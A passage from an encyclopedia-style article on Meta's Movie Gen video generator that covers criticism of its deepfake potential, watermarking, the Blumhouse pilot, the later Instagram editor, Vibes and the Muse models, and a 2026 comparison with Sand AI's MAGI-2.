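Personalization attracted the sharpest criticism. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, whose article eDiscovery Today summarises, pointed out that what Meta called personalized video had been known as deepfakes since 2017. He listed humiliating videos, compromising fake situations, fabricated historical context and pornography among the possible abuses. Movie Gen needs only one photo of a person's face, and many people have one online, so it could be used against people who have never appeared in a video.

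In Meta's tests, about a third of personalized clips did not resemble the person at all. This failure rate offers limited protection against deepfakes, because someone who wants to deceive viewers or humiliate the person can make several clips and publish only the best.

Movie Gen could not make its subjects speak, so it could not produce a fake confession or campaign speech in one step. Meta's researchers gave technical reasons for leaving out speech, so this was a limitation of the model rather than a safeguard. It also did not prevent the abuses on Edwards's list that need no speech. Microsoft had already demonstrated VASA-1, which turns one photo and an audio recording into a video of the person talking, in April 2024. According to BGR, Microsoft never offered it to consumers because of the potential for abuse. In early 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, showed OmniHuman-1, which also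 animates the body. In one clip, Taylor Swift appears to sing the theme song of the anime series *Naruto* in Japanese.

#### Changes to real footage

Gizmodo's *Meta’s Movie Gen AI Video Generator Is Capable of Making Actual Movies* called Movie Gen the most capable deepfake generator so far because it could also produce sound. But Movie Gen could not generate speech, and sound effects and music add little to a deception without it. The article also observed that Movie Gen could edit real recordings as well as generated ones, a point that deserved more attention than it got.

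In one of Meta's samples, the model adds pom-poms to the hands of a man running through a desert. The same kind of edit could put a weapon in a protester's hands. Such a fake would be convincing because the model leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, which is its greatest strength against Runway's tool. The face, the setting and the other people would all be real, so the weak likeness of the personalized videos would not matter, and a viewer who recognised the occasion would have more reason to believe the clip.

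#### Tools already on sale

One reply to these fears was that Meta had added little to what people could already buy. Gizmodo noted that Runway's Gen 3 was on sale. In a post quoted by SmallBizTechnology (2024), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, called the Chinese model Kling 1.5 "really good" and apparently on par with Movie Gen. Meta's own ratings support him, since they showed no clear winner between the two models on overall quality.

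The reply holds for videos made from a text prompt, but the main worry was personalization and precise editing, the two features that could falsify a real person's actions. According to *Movie Gen*, commercial systems lacked both. Face-swapping software had existed for years, but it needed suitable footage to put the face into. Movie Gen could generate the whole scene from a sentence.

#### Watermarks

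Al-Dahle told the Times that Meta would add watermarks identifying the videos as AI-generated, but according to the article, such tags can be removed. *Meta Enters AI Movie Fray With Video Gen and Sounds* (Crouse, 2024) describes a transparent sparkle symbol in the lower left corner of the sample clips. The symbol is easy to crop out or paint over, and Meta trained its editing model to remove objects while leaving everything else untouched.

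Crouse also reports that the announcement linked to a September account of Meta's safeguards, which describes visible and invisible watermarks for images. An invisible watermark is a set of small pixel changes that software can detect but people cannot see. If the changes extend across the whole picture, cropping a corner does not remove them. Heavy compression or running the video through another generative model can still damage them. Neither the announcement nor the safety paragraph reports a test of how well watermarks survive on Movie Gen's videos. When an audience member asked Brown about deepfakes and malicious use, he spoke only of watermarking, which he called important work, and mentioned teams at DeepMind and Meta.

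Watermarks are much more useful against careless sharing than against a determined forger, because a platform can detect an intact mark and label the video automatically. The lack of a mark doesn't prove that a video is real, since other tools may not add one. A label also does little for the victim of a sexual or humiliating deepfake, which can do harm even when every viewer knows it is fake.

#### Publishing the method

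Meta withheld the models' parameters but published the method in unusual detail. The abstract of *Movie Gen* expresses the hope that the work will speed up progress in media generation. Brown said the team had published all the technical details and called them a good starting point for anyone trying to improve video models. He contrasted this with the silence of Meta's competitors, which made it impossible to tell whether Movie Gen's advantages came from more computing power, flow matching or cleaner data.

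An outsider would struggle to reproduce the base model from the description alone, without the hundred million captioned clips and thousands of chips. Brown acknowledged that training on this scale is very hard outside industry laboratories. He also said that the data teams at large companies often far outnumber the people who design the models. A well-funded competitor has those resources, and knowing which choices had worked would save it time.

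Personalization and editing are easier to copy because both are additions to a finished video model, and the researchers explain step by step how to make the training examples for both. A developer who starts from an existing video model can skip the most expensive stage of training, and by 2025 capable models such as Wan 2.2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were free to download. The technical report is therefore useful to skilled developers, including any who want to build a deepfake tool, but of little use to someone who needs a finished tool to make a fake video of a classmate or colleague.

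## Movie Gen's later place in Meta's products

Meta planned to put Movie Gen into its own products in 2025. It has since launched several tools that generate or edit images and video, but has credited Movie Gen for only one, a video editor with preset effects, launched in June 2025.

### The Blumhouse pilot

On 17 October 2024, less than two weeks after the announcement, Meta described a pilot with Blumhouse, a production company best known for horror films. Blumhouse chose the filmmakers: Aneesh Chaganty, who directed the thriller *Searching*; the actor and director Casey Affleck; and the Spurlock Sisters, who had taken part in a Blumhouse writing fellowship. The filmmakers tried the tools alongside Meta's researchers and used the clips in longer pieces, according to Meta's *Partnering with Blumhouse, creators, and the entertainment industry* (2024). Online creators, including the artist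 Paige Piskin and the travel photographer Eric Rubens, also made experimental videos.

Chaganty's short film, *i h8 ai*, went up on the Movie Gen web page immediately, and Meta described the other two films as forthcoming. In December 2026, the page still showed only Chaganty's film, although the others may have come out elsewhere. The creators' clips on the page use both generation and editing. Piskin, for example, generated a small tarantula with a kitten's face and edited a dog into a baby dragon.

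Meta wrote that the models had helped the directors explore visual direction, tone and mood more quickly, and that unexpected responses to prompts had given them ideas. The directors also used the audio model for background sound and effects. Jason Blum, the founder of Blumhouse, had welcomed the chance for filmmakers to comment on the technology's "pros and cons". Meta said it would act on the directors' "actionable, concrete feedback" before any public release, but it did not name any faults they had found, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well Movie Gen worked for professionals.

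TheWrap's *Blumhouse Partners With Meta to Make Short Films* ended with a remark by the actor and director Justine Bateman that Hollywood's adoption of AI will "burn down the business". She made the remark at a conference the week before, so she was criticising the industry in general, not this pilot.

Connor Hayes said in Meta's post that the company did not plan to use Movie Gen models in any public product until the following year. He gave an earliest date but did not promise a launch. Some outlets still reported his statement as a promise. TheWrap, for example, wrote that Movie Gen would be available in apps like Instagram and Facebook in 2025.

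### Video editing, promised for Instagram

On 19 December 2024 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, posted a video about AI editing tools for the app. Digital Camera World's *Instagram founder teases AI video tool* describes how the software moves him from a couch to Paris, changes his outfit, puts a hippo next to him and turns him into a puppet. Followers noticed that he had not labelled the video as AI-generated. He was openly demonstrating the technology, so he probably didn't deceive anyone, but Meta had promised two months earlier to mark Movie Gen's videos.

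Mosseri said that users would be able to change almost anything in a video with a text prompt. He was "hoping to bring this to Instagram next year", according to Engadget's *Meta’s AI video editing features are coming to Instagram next year*. Engadget wrote that the features were based on Movie Gen research, but SiliconANGLE reported in *Instagram to add video editing features powered by Meta’s Movie Gen* (2024) that the model itself would power them.

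The tool that Meta launched in June 2025 did much less than the preview. Users chose from more than 50 presets instead of typing instructions. The presets offered effects such as making a video look like a comic book or adding dreamy light to a rainy street. The tool was available in the Meta AI app, on its website and in Edits, Meta's video-editing app, in the United States and more than a dozen other countries. Users could share the results to Instagram, but the tool was not available in Instagram itself at launch. Meta (2025) promised to let users write their own prompts later that year.

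A fixed menu of presets also prevents most of the harmful edits critics feared in 2024. For example, someone who can only choose a comic-book style cannot put a weapon in a protester's hands. Meta did not give safety as its reason for starting with presets.

At launch, users could transform ten seconds of a video for free "for a limited time", and The Decoder pointed out that Meta did not say how long the offer would last. Meta later made ten seconds the maximum. On a 2026 help page, Meta still gives that limit and describes editing as regenerating a video in a new style from options the user selects.

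Meta described the editor as "inspired by our Movie Gen models" and wrote that it was "using this research" to bring the feature to market. This is the clearest link between Movie Gen and a finished product, but it doesn't establish that the product ran on Movie Gen. The editor could have used the 30-billion-parameter model, a smaller version of it or a new model that Meta trained with the same methods. The editor's ten-second limit doesn't show which model it used. Ten seconds at 24 frames per second is 240 frames, just under the 256 that Movie Gen can produce, but ten seconds was a common length. PixelDance, which ByteDance introduced in October 2024, also made ten-second clips, according to *Generative Video Takes Off*.

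### Vibes

In September 2025 Meta added Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, to the Meta AI app and website. Users could make a video from scratch, start from their own material or remix someone else's video by changing its style or adding music. They could post the result to the feed or to Instagram and Facebook. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) does not mention Movie Gen or any other company's model.

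Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on Threads that Meta was still working on its own models and had partnered with Midjourney and Black Forest Labs for the early version of Vibes, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta is launching Vibes*. Both companies are best known for image generators. Meta was therefore relying on outside suppliers for its main AI video product almost a year after announcing that raters preferred its own video model to most of its rivals.

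Wang did not explain there which supplier's model did what, or why Meta needed them. Movie Gen was expensive to run, which may be one reason. Another possible reason is that newer models had overtaken it. His wording does not rule out some Meta technology in Vibes, perhaps the editor that Meta had launched in the same app three months earlier, but Meta did not say that Movie Gen was part of the feed.

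By 2026 Vibes also had its own app and website. Everything users post there is public, and other users can remix it. The feed accepts only videos, so users must animate an AI-generated picture before posting it, according to Meta's help pages.

### Muse Image and Muse Video

On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator, and previewed Muse Video. They were the first media models from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Wang leads.

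While making a picture, Muse Image can search the web for facts and reference images, write code to draw an accurate graph or QR code, and check its own draft and redo whatever is wrong. The self-correction emerged without being designed during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good output, because corrected images earned higher rewards. Meta's researchers also found that generating several images and keeping the best one soon stopped improving quality, while spending the same computation on reasoning kept helping for longer. Movie Gen Audio had relied on the first method, keeping the best of eight candidates.

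Muse Video and Muse Image share their pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Muse Video has "native audio support", whereas Movie Gen needed a separate model to add sound to a finished clip. Meta acknowledged that Muse Video still had trouble synchronising sound with picture and making fast motion physically accurate.

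On 5 July, Muse Video ranked third for text-to-video on Arena, a public site where people compare the outputs of two models and vote for the better one. Muse Image ranked second in three image categories. These rankings are better evidence than Meta's own 2024 tests of Movie Gen, but they can go out of date within months because the field changes so quickly.

Muse Image was available immediately in the Meta AI app and website, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and on WhatsApp in some countries. By August, Meta was also offering it to outside developers, but did not list Muse Video among the models available to them. In July, Meta had described Muse Video as "coming soon to creators and in Meta AI". It was still using that wording in late October, and does not appear to have launched the model by early December 2026.

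Meta did not mention Movie Gen in the July announcement. A new division built both models on a shared base, which suggests a fresh start, though Muse Video could have inherited data, code or methods from the older project. Meta did not publish the details that would settle this. It had released a 92-page report on Movie Gen, but it did not disclose Muse Video's parameter count, training data or maximum clip length.

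Movie Gen's influence is easier to document outside Meta, where the MMAudio and HunyuanVideo-Foley teams tested their own audio models on its published clips.

Meta also has a product called Muse, which is a personal agent rather than a media model. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and can work on long tasks with less prompting than a chatbot needs. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In November, Wang announced that users could turn their agent's avatar into a dancing video, as Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* reports. Some video model must generate the dances, but that alone does not show that the model is Muse Video.

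#### Photos from public Instagram accounts

Muse Image launched with a feature that revived the consent problem Movie Gen had raised in 2024. In the Meta AI app, users could tag any adult's public Instagram account in a prompt, and the model would use photos from the account to generate a picture that included that person. Meta suggested using the feature for party invitations and personalized graphics. People who did not want to appear in these images had to opt out in their settings or make their accounts private. Meta did not notify account holders when somebody used their photos, as Tubefilter (2026) notes, citing The New York Times.

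An opt-out protects only people who know about the feature, and without notifications many would never have found out. Tagging an account also let users skip finding and uploading a photo of the person, which Movie Gen's personalization would have required.

Privacy advocates and the entertainment industry quickly objected. Privacy International told the BBC that AI companies were treating people's images and data as raw material. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, advised opting out, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

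Meta withdrew the feature on Friday 10 July, three days after launching it. The company said it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark" (Euronext). Muse Image stayed online, and Quartz (2026) also describes the removal as affecting only this feature. The model still accepts photos as input, so a user can presumably save a picture from a public account and upload it, unless Meta's filters block the request. Removing the tag made misuse less convenient but did not ensure that the person in a photo had agreed.

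Meta had meanwhile made some progress on watermarks. Images made with Muse Image in the Meta AI app or on its website carry Content Seal, an invisible mark that Meta says survives cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots. Meta also previewed a tool that lets anyone check an image for the mark. As of July, it planned to extend Content Seal to video but had not yet done so.

### Video generation by late 2026

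The public could already use Runway, Luma and Kling to generate video when Meta tested Movie Gen against them in September 2024. OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users in the United States and Canada on 9 December 2024, two months after Meta's announcement, and launched Sora 2 with a social app on 30 September 2025.

OpenAI then closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and ended developers' access on 24 September. It gave no specific reason, but press reports pointed to cost, a shortage of computing power and a shift towards business products. By one estimate, Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, while its users fell from a peak of around a million to fewer than 500,000. If both figures are right, OpenAI was eventually spending more than $2 per user per day. Meta's 2024 complaint that video generation was too expensive for a product therefore looks reasonable, even though the cost per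 clip has probably fallen since.

Sand AI's MAGI-2, announced on 24 November 2026, gives an idea of how far the technology has advanced since Movie Gen. The MAGI-2 figures below come from *MAGI-2* (2026).

| | Movie Gen, October 2024 | MAGI-2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 16 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Frame rate at that length | 16 per second | 25 per second |
| Frames | 256 | 750 |
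| Highest resolution | 1080p, after upsampling | 1080p, after upsampling |
| Sound | Separate model, effects and music only | Same model, including lip-synced speech |
| Parameters | 30 billion for video, 13 billion for audio | 480 billion, of which about 28 billion are active |
| Release of the model | Withheld | Open-source release promised |

The difference in length is the least impressive, because ByteDance's Seaweed was already making 30-second clips in October 2024. Speech is a more important difference. MAGI-2 processes text, video and sound as one sequence, so it can generate a voice together with the lip movements. It can also edit existing footage and use up to 20 images, videos and sound recordings as references.

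MAGI-2 uses about 28 billion parameters to process each token, slightly fewer than Movie Gen Video, which uses all 30 billion of its parameters. MAGI-2 is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains many small networks and sends each token to a few of them. This lets it store 16 times as many parameters as Movie Gen Video while doing about the same parameter arithmetic per token. In the usual version of this design, heavily used experts overload some chips while others sit idle. Sand AI splits each token into fixed slices, each with its own set of experts, so every chip receives a predictable amount of data. Attention between tokens takes additional computation, which outsiders cannot estimate until Sand AI publishes its promised technical report.

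Sand AI also reports that MAGI-2 scored 151.8 points higher than its own August preview on the video leaderboards of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averaged over four tasks. These scores use the Elo system, which comes from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by D points should win this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A difference of 151.8 points corresponds to a win share of about 71 percent, or a net win rate of about 41. In 2024, Movie Gen's net win rate against Runway Gen3, one of the leading commercial products at the time, was 35. Sand AI thus made a larger jump in three months than Movie Gen's lead over Runway, although the preview was a much smaller research model.
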